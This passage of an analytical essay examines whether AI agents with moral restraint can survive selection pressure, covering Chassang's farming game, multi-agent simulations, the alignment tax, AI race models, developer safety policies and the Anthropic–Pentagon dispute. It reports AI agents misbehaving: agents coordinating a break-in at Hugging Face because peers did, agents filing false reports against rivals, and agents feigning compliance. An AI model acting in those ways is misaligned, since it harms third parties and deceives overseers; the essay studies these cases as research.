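Selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents. But the selfish agents were poor competitors by design. Unlike a growth maximizer, which would look after its copies, they gave their children no food, although newborns were too weak to do well alone.

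The kin-focused agents are a closer match because they invested in their own line and treated everyone else as a means to an end. They did best when food was plentiful, partly by living off the generosity of universal agents. When food was scarce or communication was limited, they died out in all eight runs because others avoided them or they couldn't arrange joint hunts. So agents devoted to their own line can win or lose depending on how much they need outsiders. With only four to eight runs per condition, the exact counts could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

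### The missing test

None of these experiments has agents with moral options compete against otherwise identical maximizers. Zhou and colleagues come close, but their types differ in whom they care about, not in whether they may settle for less. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also comes close. It has a model trained to be "moral" compete on price with one trained to be "rational" for 300 rounds. Even under a prompt that favoured collusion, the moral agent charged about 1.68, well below the monopoly price of 1.93. But this experiment also changes what the agent prefers, so it can't isolate the effect of permission not to maximize.

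A better test would use one base model with four sets of instructions:

1. Maximize the client's profit.
2. Maximize the client's profit without lying, colluding or making threats.
3. Pursue the client's profit, with permission to decline some gains for moral reasons.
4. Pursue the client's profit with the same permission and the same prohibitions.

Comparing the first and second groups would show how much the constraints disadvantage an agent, and comparing the second and fourth would show how much moral options disadvantage an agent that already has constraints. A fifth group could follow the second set of instructions but lose money at random, as much on average as the fourth group gives up. If the fourth and fifth groups shrank equally fast, the fourth group's restraint would be bringing it no benefit. If the fourth group did better, other agents would probably be rewarding its restraint.

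The agents would need opportunities to decline a gain, such as a chance to take advantage of a supplier in trouble or a weakened rival. The researchers would also have to record how often the agents declined, because an agent may have permission to decline and never use it.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations with AI agents often have only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. This test would need a larger market in which agents trade repeatedly and the profitable ones are copied more often. Each type should start at 10%, 50% and 90% of the population in different runs, since a strategy that does well when rare may fail when common. Researchers should also vary profit margins and whether agents can see one another's past behaviour. As in the arithmetic markets, a control with random copying would show how much the instructions drift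 without selection.

The hardest part would be detecting small losses. For the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of paired runs needed is about

8 × (standard deviation of the profit gap ÷ average profit gap)².

Suppose the gap in yearly profit between two types of agent varies by 20 percentage points from run to run. Detecting an average gap of 5 points would take about 128 runs, and detecting a gap of 1 point would take 3,200. With twenty runs, the number in the vending machine study, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. But a one-point gap matters once it compounds. Researchers could detect the loss more easily in individual deals, as with the purchasing agent's overpayments, and then calculate its effect on an agent's share over time.

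The most informative experiments would use conditions that favour maximizers, with thin margins, hidden records and partners who never meet twice. If agents with constraints and moral options kept their share under those conditions while actually using their options, the outcompetition argument would be seriously weakened. If they lost share even with wide margins and visible records, they would need outside support to survive.

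## Enforcement by other agents

An agent that gains by being ruthless can still fall behind its competitors if others refuse to deal with it. One restrained agent's refusal has little effect, but a large group of restrained agents that trade only with each other might have more. Chassang asks whether such a group could keep AI systems useful to people after people had lost control of them.

### The farming game

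In Chassang's model, AI farmers grow either barley or hops, and they need both to make beer. Each round has three stages:

1. **Planting.** Each farmer chooses which seeds to plant.
2. **Trading.** Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. Each reads the other's principles and accepts or refuses. If both accept, both get beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. **Expansion.** Each farmer gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest. Some farms then die, and farmers win the vacant ones in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its winner's principles.

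People write the initial principles but have no power after that. Unlike the people in Lo and Zhao's model, they can't reward or repair helpful agents, so only other farmers can put a selfish farmer at a disadvantage. Beer that goes to humans doesn't help any farmer grow.

Suppose every farmer gives away half its beer and trades with anyone. A selfish newcomer that keeps all its beer trades just as often and invests twice as much, so selfish farmers take over.

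### The last layer of enforcement

If all the farmers refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, a lone selfish newcomer gets no beer and dies out. But a newcomer that shares half its beer and trades with anybody does as well as the others, because they have no rule against it. It does better than they do if a selfish farmer is around, because it makes a trade that they refuse. Nothing eliminates this lenient type, and once it is common, selfish farmers can find trading partners again.

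Adding a second rule, to refuse anyone who trades with selfish farmers, would not solve the problem. Nobody would check whether their partners enforce this rule, so a farmer could drop it without penalty. Chassang proves that any fixed number of such rules fails in this way, because nobody enforces the last one. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the same difficulty in human societies, where people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish.

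Chassang's solution is a rule that refers to itself. A farmer refuses any partner that doesn't share, doesn't enforce sharing, or doesn't have this same rule. Farmers with the rule will refuse one that drops any part of it, so there is no last layer of enforcement that a farmer can safely drop. The rule depends on partners being able to see it, like the visible preferences that work as commitments in bargaining.

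Suppose newcomers make up a fraction e of the population, and enforcers give away a fraction s of their beer. An enforcer finds a willing partner 1 − e of the time and invests the rest of its beer. A newcomer can trade only with other newcomers, so it invests at most e. The enforcers grow faster if

(1 − s) × (1 − e) > e,

which means that e must be below (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s). If enforcers give away half their beer, they can drive out any group of newcomers smaller than a third of the population. If they give away a tenth, the limit is about 47%.

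This makes a population of enforcers evolutionarily stable, but a wholly selfish population is stable too, because a lone enforcer in it refuses every partner and makes no beer.

### Repeated mutation

That kind of stability means only that the population can resist one small group of newcomers. In practice, new types would keep appearing as agents rewrote their principles or developers retrained them, and eventually there might be enough of them to move the population out of its stable state.

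Suppose nine of ten farmers are enforcers who give away half their beer, and the tenth has just turned selfish. Because luck affects which farms die and who wins the vacant ones, the selfish type has about a 2.6% chance of eventually taking over. A single enforcer among nine selfish farmers has only about a 0.005% chance, so losing enforcement is 512 times as likely as regaining it.

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers among N farmers is

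x ÷ (1 + x), where x = (1 − s)^(N − 1).

With ten farmers, this gives about 28% if enforcers give away a tenth of their beer and 0.2% if they give away half. With 100 farmers, the share is only 0.003% even if they give away a tenth.

The formula gives where a population spends its time in the very long run, but not how soon it gets there. With 100 farmers and half the beer going to humans, a lone selfish mutant takes over about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. A large population of enforcers could therefore last indefinitely if mutants appeared one at a time. The realistic danger is that many farmers change at once, for example because a developer updates the model they all run on.

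In another respect, the formula is too optimistic. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle about humans than to rediscover it.

### Enforcers that adjust to their numbers

Enforcers do badly when they are in the minority because they refuse most trades and give away part of their small earnings. Chassang therefore proposes a pragmatic enforcer, which behaves selfishly when its type is rare. Once its type reaches some threshold of at least half the population, it trades only with its own kind. It starts giving beer to humans at a higher threshold and gives the full amount only when its type dominates.

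In one of Chassang's examples, these thresholds are 50%, 85% and 95%, and the full amount is half. The table shows the average amount each type invests per farmer.

| Pragmatic enforcers in the population | Trade with selfish farmers? | Give to humans | Pragmatic farmer invests | Selfish farmer invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | No | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.40 |
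| 90% | No | 25% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 97% | No | 50% | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The pragmatic type never does worse than the selfish one. Chassang proves that with only these two types and rare mutations, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. People seem to use force in a similar way. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) observes that people often punish free-riders as a group, and do so when it is an efficient way to sustain cooperation.

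The drawback of this durability is that humans get nothing in the example until 85% of farmers are pragmatic. The model also leaves out a way for the rule to decay. While pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, they act just like selfish farmers, so an enforcer that lost its commitment to share would suffer no disadvantage. If they stayed in the minority long enough, few of them might still have the commitment when their numbers recovered.

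### A hundred farms over a hundred rounds

Chassang also ran the game with language models. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. All the farms in a run started with the same short constitution, and each of the four constitutions had ten runs:

- **Altruist.** Give at least 50% of the beer to humans.
- **Altruistic enforcer.** Also refuse partners that don't commit to giving at least 40%.
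- **Norm enforcer.** Also refuse partners that don't require their own partners to be selective, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer.** Give 50% if the partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trading rules if farms gave humans more than 40% of the beer in the last round. If they gave less, require only that a partner gives something.

Forty farms changed hands every round. Each round, there was also a 25% chance for each farm that the model would rewrite one of its principles using only the latest round's history. Every farm then revised its whole list of principles. This list was the farm's only memory and could hold just ten principles, so commitments to humans took up space that could have gone to notes on which seeds grew best.

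| Constitution | Average share given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement clearly helped. The self-referring rule added less benefit than the theory suggests, because norm enforcers refused so many trades that humans got hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades but gave humans 25% more beer than norm enforcers did, though the difference was borderline statistically significant.

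Giving started near 50% and kept declining under every constitution. In the last twenty rounds, it averaged about 6% under the first three. Under the pragmatic constitution, it stayed higher than with either of the other kinds of enforcer. Farms usually weakened their commitment to humans, added conditions to it or merged it with advice about growth, and rarely deleted it. They also kept refusing trades after they had mostly stopped sharing, so by the end the refusals destroyed beer without protecting anyone.

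Selection may not have caused all of this decline. Chassang included no control run in which farms spread at random, so rewriting alone could have eroded the commitments. Chassang also used a high mutation rate to save computing time, so the decline is weak evidence of how many years real agents would take to drift.

The ranking was similar with other models. Ten runs with the small open model Qwen3-8B produced averages of 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang ran each constitution once under each of two methods of rewriting principles. Pragmatic enforcers gave the most under both methods, but ordinary enforcers did better than norm enforcers under one of them.

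### Moral options and conditional restraint

Chassang doesn't discuss moral options, so applying these results to agents that have them is an inference. An agent with a strict duty to give away half its output must keep giving when selfish agents outnumber it, and selection then removes it. An agent with a moral option could stop giving and resume later without violating its principles. Chassang makes the more general point that a principle that eases in bad times may outlast one that demands full compliance and gets its followers eliminated.

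But a moral option suits only the lenient half of the pragmatic rule. The demanding half applies when pragmatic enforcers are common, and it requires them to share and to refuse partners that don't. This half has to be a duty, because a moral option would permit a farmer to leave both to its neighbours, which brings back the problem of the last layer.

A conditional duty could even make moral options unnecessary. "Give half whenever most others do, and otherwise give what you can afford" is strict, but it still adapts to circumstances. Moral options therefore have an advantage over duties only where designers can't write the conditions in advance and the agent has to judge for itself. Relying on the agent's judgement also has a drawback, because partners can check a written threshold more easily.

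Prohibitions on serious harm should not bend in this way. An agent that donates less when it is outnumbered is still safe, but one that turns to sabotage is not. *Alignment by Socialization* gives some support for treating donations and prohibitions differently. It compares an agent that learns from experience when people want a rule followed with one that has a fixed prohibition. If people never want the rule broken, a learner that starts with no opinion still breaks it 4.5 times on average in 139 encounters, while the agent with the prohibition never does. But if people want an exception 5% of the time, the lineage of the agent with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average, because copies that refuse a wanted exception leave no successors, while the learner's lineage survives.

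Fixed prohibitions work best where designers are sure of the rule, especially where a single violation could end the whole deployment. Rules about how generous to be toward people or rivals have many more exceptions, so flexibility is more useful there.

### Hidden principles and self-sufficient agents

Farmers in the game can read each other's principles before they trade. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but that outsiders would struggle to check whether a model applies it to every decision. A full check could also expose trade secrets. Agents could instead judge partners by their past conduct, if they can observe it.

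The more enforcers give away, the more often they have to detect impostors. Suppose almost all farmers are enforcers who give away a fraction s of their output, and an impostor publishes the same principles but secretly gives nothing. If partners detect the impostor and refuse to trade with it a fraction d of the time, it invests 1 − d on average, while an honest enforcer invests 1 − s. The impostor dies out only if d is greater than s. Enforcers who give away half their output therefore have to catch impostors more than half the time, while those who give away a tenth have to catch them just over a tenth of the time. If each side of a trade also wrongly refuses an honest partner 10% of the time, enforcers who give away half have to catch impostors about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

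The second assumption is that agents need each other. Chassang accepts that a boycott can't work if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated firms, since these could grow their own barley and hops. Suppose a selfish farmer can make a fraction v of its normal output without trading. It still outgrows the enforcers who boycott it if v is greater than 1 − s. For example, if enforcers give away half of their output, an AI company that can do slightly more than half of its usual business in-house still outgrows them.

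The one-third limit assumes that farmers meet at random. If selfish farmers can arrange to trade mostly with one another, even a tiny group of them can outgrow enforcers that give away half.

Competition between groups may have helped to make humans moral, but it would work against AI agents that enforce giving to humans. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson argued in 2003 that people's willingness to punish cheats, even when this left them worse off, could have spread because groups with enough punishers cooperated better and did better than other groups, and people copied them. As Chassang points out, a group of AI farmers gains nothing from giving beer to humans. If an economy of enforcers that give away half competed with a separate, selfish economy, the selfish one would invest twice as much.

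This contrast is less discouraging for kinds of restraint that do help the group. Agents that refuse to lie to one another, or that spare one another in a bad year, might form a more productive economy, and the argument by Boyd and his co-authors could then apply to them. But people outside that economy would not be guaranteed a share of its output.

The game understates how well enforcement can work because its farmers follow inherited principles and don't respond to incentives, so selection has to remove the selfish ones. A calculating growth maximizer facing a boycott would give away half its beer until the boycott ended. Humans would be just as well off in the meantime, as long as the enforcers stayed in the majority and could see how much the maximizer gave.

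### False reports and misdirected punishment

Enforcement also gives ruthless agents a new way to harm their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) ran three simulations in which AI agents could report one another for breaking rules. Marketing agents competed for votes on social media, chatbots competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to be bad. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made them bad by training them on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to markets or reporting.

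Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because a company that overfishes hurts all the others, so even a selfish agent wants to remove the real offender. In the other two simulations, an agent benefits from removing any competitor.

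Having a small language model check each report helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another one next round. Removing agents for failed reports deterred some liars but also punished honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than random removal. The most reliable system gave each agent a reputation equal to

(2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + false reports)),

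where the sum in the last bracket runs up to the number of false reports. With k = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67, falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. Reports from agents with poor reputations carry less weight. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Enforcement among AI agents can therefore work, but it needs a platform to keep the records, which the farming game doesn't have.

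AI agents have a mixed record when they punish one another directly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to penalize each other. People contribute more when they can punish, but the AI agents often punished the wrong players, including the most generous ones, and cooperation didn't improve at any model size tested. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents learned to punish those who failed to punish cheats, as Chassang's rule requires. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who tried to stop the cheating.

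A real incident in the summer of 2026 also shows agents failing to restrain each other. According to *Alignment by Socialization*, about 1,200 AI agents were working on separate security tasks in an OpenAI evaluation when they found a way to share messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, but that didn't stop the others. Chassang quotes one agent that recognized the attack was outside its task and went ahead because "peers doing it". The bad behaviour spread through messages, without any agent having to copy itself, so a boycott of particular lineages would not prevent it.

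### How harsh penalties have to be

A penalty that only reduces the reward for breaking the rules may not preserve any restraint. In the earlier example from *Alignment by Socialization*, breaking the rules to complete the task was rewarded in 90% of cycles, and the best policy was to do it 90% of the time. Copies that broke the rules in the other 10% of cycles left no successors. If they keep 5% of their successors, the best rate rises to about 95%. If they keep 10%, the lineage that always puts its task first grows fastest. In general, a penalty preserves some restraint only if it eliminates a larger fraction of the violators' successors than the fraction of cycles that reward breaking the rules. If 99% of cycles reward it, the penalty has to eliminate more than 99% of those successors.

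The effect of enforcement also depends on whether one judgement covers all the copies. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. If every copy faces the same judgement in each cycle, the fastest-growing lineage again completes the task 80% of the time. If judgements are shared in only half of the cycles and each customer decides separately in the rest, it completes the task 88% of the time. If customers always decide separately, it always completes the task, because losing a fifth of its customers each cycle is a steady, predictable loss. Refusals by scattered trading partners are therefore a weaker protection than a standard that a major platform applies to every copy at once.

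Such severe penalties could also favour agents that only pretend to comply, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Most of the restraint that enforcers see might then be fake, unless they are good at detecting pretence.

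## Developers, buyers and governments: who would pay to keep the latitude

For now, AI agents spread only when people build them and pay to run them, so developers, customers and governments could keep agents with latitude in use even where other agents don't penalize ruthless ones. Their support matters most while people still have control, since in Lo and Zhao's model restraint can decline once control ends. Whether they provide that support depends on how much they would lose by doing so.

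### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the money, speed or performance that a developer or user gives up for a safer system. Suppose a manufacturer can rent any of three purchasing agents for the same fee. The first lies to suppliers whenever a lie lowers the price. The second has a constraint against lying and saves the manufacturer $1,000 less a year. The third has the same constraint but also has moral options, which it uses to spare suppliers in trouble, and it saves another $2,000 less. The manufacturer has a 1% chance each year of losing $500,000 in a lawsuit with the first agent, and a 0.2% chance with either of the others.

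| Agent | Savings on parts | Average legal losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Constraint against lying | $99,000 | $1,000 | $98,000 |
| Constraint and moral options | $97,000 | $1,000 | $96,000 |

The most restrained agent saves a buyer 3% less than the unrestrained one, but is worth $1,000 more once the buyer counts the cost of lawsuits. The buyer would do even better with an agent that had the constraint but not the latitude to do less than maximize. A seller might get customers to accept that latitude by bundling it with honesty, but only until a competitor offered honesty without it.

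Beren Millidge has argued that people often overestimate the alignment tax, because some constraints make a system worth buying. After its first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any kind of text, but most of its output is useless to a business. Training it to follow instructions rules out most of those outputs, and customers pay for the result. Other constraints remove abilities that no buyer wants. Nobody today would pay extra for an AI that can plan billions of years ahead, so limiting its plans to a much shorter period would lose the seller almost nothing.

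Critics replied that planning a month ahead is more valuable than planning a day ahead, and planning a year ahead is more valuable still. Buyers would therefore keep pushing for longer plans, even if the longest ones were worthless to them. It is also unclear how a developer could reliably limit how far ahead an agent plans.

Millidge's argument is convincing for constraints that protect the buyer. It is weaker for moral options, because the benefits of generosity mostly go to someone else. A manufacturer that depended on the supplier might still gain from generosity. If losing the supplier would cost $50,000, and sparing it makes that loss 4 percentage points less likely, the expected saving covers the $2,000 cost of sparing it. But a competent profit maximizer would spare the supplier in that case too. Latitude makes a difference only when the buyer would lose money by sparing the supplier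 and is willing to do so.

Millidge also pointed out that a small tax is intolerable only in a very competitive market. Millidge expected a few large, cautious companies to dominate AI and their arms race to settle quickly into a comfortable oligopoly. A reader replied that the nuclear arms race took more than half a century to calm down.

### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The number of teams and their hostility to one another are central to the model. Each team's skill is set by chance between 0 and a maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

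Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Enmity is the fraction of that value a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it considers a rival's success half as good as its own.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

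or zero if the result is negative. The table gives the chance of disaster under this and two other assumptions about what teams know, with a maximum skill of 2.

| Whose skill each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

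More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less to lose by being careless. When nobody knows anyone's skill, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut hurts the team mainly in races it would have won anyway, which are half of its races when two teams compete and a fifth when five do.

When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but to stay ahead it must keep its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. Suppose it leads by 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution to win, so the leader's safety level can be at most 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own, and the leader's limit rises to 0.6. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety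 to 0.3, and a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the leader's.

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. When teams know only their own skill, less skilled teams take more risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them wins. With a maximum skill of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

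An agent's latitude could be one of the precautions developers give up, for example by no longer letting their AI systems wait for human approval. The model suggests that developers are most likely to keep such precautions when they have few rivals and don't dread a rival's success. It also suggests that public rankings of AI systems could be dangerous, since they show each developer how close its competitors are. But the model covers only knowledge of rivals' skill. Knowledge of rivals' safety measures might help, because developers need it to check whether others are keeping an agreement.

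### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a government should intervene in such a race. In their model, a team that ignores safety works faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

Suppose a reckless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 60% chance of a setback. The prize is worth 100 to a careful team. The model averages gains over time, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth 150 to a reckless team that avoids a setback. Teams that finish together share the prize. In a short race, where the prize matters far more than any profits along the way, each team can expect roughly these gains:

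| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team gets | 50 | 0 |
| Reckless team gets | 60 | 30 |

Recklessness pays better whatever the rival does, yet two reckless teams get 30 each when they could have had 50. A rule that made both of them careful would benefit both. If a reckless team works s times as fast as a careful one, regulation improves the outcome of a short race when

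1 − 1/s < chance of a setback < 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, that range runs from 33% to 78%. Above 78%, careful teams prevail without regulation. Below 33%, forcing two reckless teams to be careful would leave both worse off. The upper limit rises with more teams, because it is more likely that at least one team will be reckless and win.

In a long race, yearly profits matter more than the final prize, and careful teams usually prevail without help. When setbacks are fairly unlikely, these teams can be too careful, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging more risk-taking.

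That advice would be dangerous for AI that could cause a catastrophe, because the model measures social welfare by the teams' average gains and leaves out harm to anyone else. At a 20% chance of a setback, two reckless teams earn an average of 120 points between them and two careful ones earn 100. If each setback also did 60 points of damage to people outside the race, the average damage would be 24, reducing the reckless teams' net benefit to 96. The case for regulation therefore begins at a lower risk than the formula gives, and much lower if a setback could kill millions of people.

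### Company promises that depend on rivals

Han and colleagues also consider a team that starts out careful and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. In a short race, this works no better than always being careful, because losing a single round is enough to lose the prize. In a long race, the threat of copying helps keep rivals careful. Two leading AI developers have safety policies that similarly depend on what their rivals do.

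OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

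The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to follow them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An earlier version had committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

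Anthropic's reason is a version of the outcompetition argument. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while the others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its requirements after a rival has been careless, while Anthropic will tighten its own once others have tightened theirs. Either approach could work if developers could check on one another. In the example from Han and colleagues, two teams would get 50 each instead of 30 if each promised to be careful as long as the other was, and both could verify it. Without verification, each may expect the other to be careless. If every developer waited for the others to tighten their rules first, none would.

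Anthropic also has a plan that could protect latitude more directly. It intends to keep records of all its important development work and have AI search them for problems, including training that departs from its published constitution for Claude. If a constitution contained moral options, the search could reveal that training had removed them. But Anthropic describes this plan as a public goal rather than a hard commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic could also rewrite the constitution if an option became too expensive.

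### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Some buyers may punish restraint instead of paying for it. Anthropic supplied Claude to American defence agencies on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

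According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

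Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. The California court suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for treating it as a saboteur. It also said the department was free to choose another vendor.

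A parallel designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch.

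The appeals court's reasoning matters for latitude because it covered Claude's training as well as Anthropic's contract. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was less troubled by similar evidence. The refusals it discussed involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

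Anthropic lost some business quickly. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood. The California court suspended many of the restrictions within a month, so the case doesn't show how much a developer would lose if a government fully enforced such a ban. The department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which suggests that it still wanted the product.

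The two limits in dispute were prohibitions that Anthropic had set, not moral options that Claude held. An agent with moral options might worry such a buyer even more. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department by arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". With a fixed list of forbidden uses, a commander at least knows in advance what the system won't do. If the agent could also decline lawful tasks whenever it judged restraint worthwhile, the commander would have to guess which tasks it would decline.

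### A model that gave something up and kept its lead

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). On 3 December the model still led all open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

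The alignment tax here seems to have been small, but so was the gain in safety. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, it scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored only 33%. The index measures ability, not sales, so we can't tell from it whether Moonshot lost any customers.

Moonshot had an easier choice than Anthropic because most customers never ask a model to break into a computer, whereas the Pentagon objected to limits on what it might want to do itself. A developer will therefore probably find it much easier to remove abilities that few customers want than to refuse a large customer something that customer considers essential.

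Moonshot's limit was also a developer's decision. A model that lacks the skill to carry out an attack isn't using a moral option when it doesn't attack. So neither case shows whether buyers would accept an agent that could do more for them but sometimes chooses not to.

### What new laws could protect

A law can reduce the disadvantage of restraint by imposing the same rules on every competitor, as Baumol recommended for pollution. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, but their other provisions differ.

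| Proposal | Main differences | Possible effect on agents with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Might keep the most dangerous rivals off the market |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Makes rivals wait too, so a careful developer loses less time |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Makes some ruthless conduct expensive and might slow the fastest rivals |

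All three would mainly prevent the worst conduct, and none would directly protect moral options. A purchasing agent that pushed struggling suppliers into bankruptcy by legal means would probably not count as dangerous under any of them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions, so it might not apply to hard bargaining that the client wanted.

The indirect help could still be substantial. If a rival's advantage comes from sabotage or fraud, blocking it removes a competitor whose methods a restrained agent couldn't safely copy. A limit on growth could help even more, because small differences in growth compound. If one developer's systems improved by 10% a cycle and a more careful developer's by 9%, a cap of 9% would keep the two level, but a cap of 12% would change nothing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't start for 18 months, which is too late if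 a 100-day lead could decide the race.

A law to protect latitude would be hard to write, because a regulator would have to distinguish an agent that spares a supplier on principle from one that bargains badly. Lawmakers could more easily require the generous act, for example by setting minimum terms for suppliers in financial trouble. That would put every buyer in the same position, but it would make the generous act a duty instead of an option.

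### International agreements

National laws don't bind foreign rivals, so some governments are also seeking agreements with one another. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

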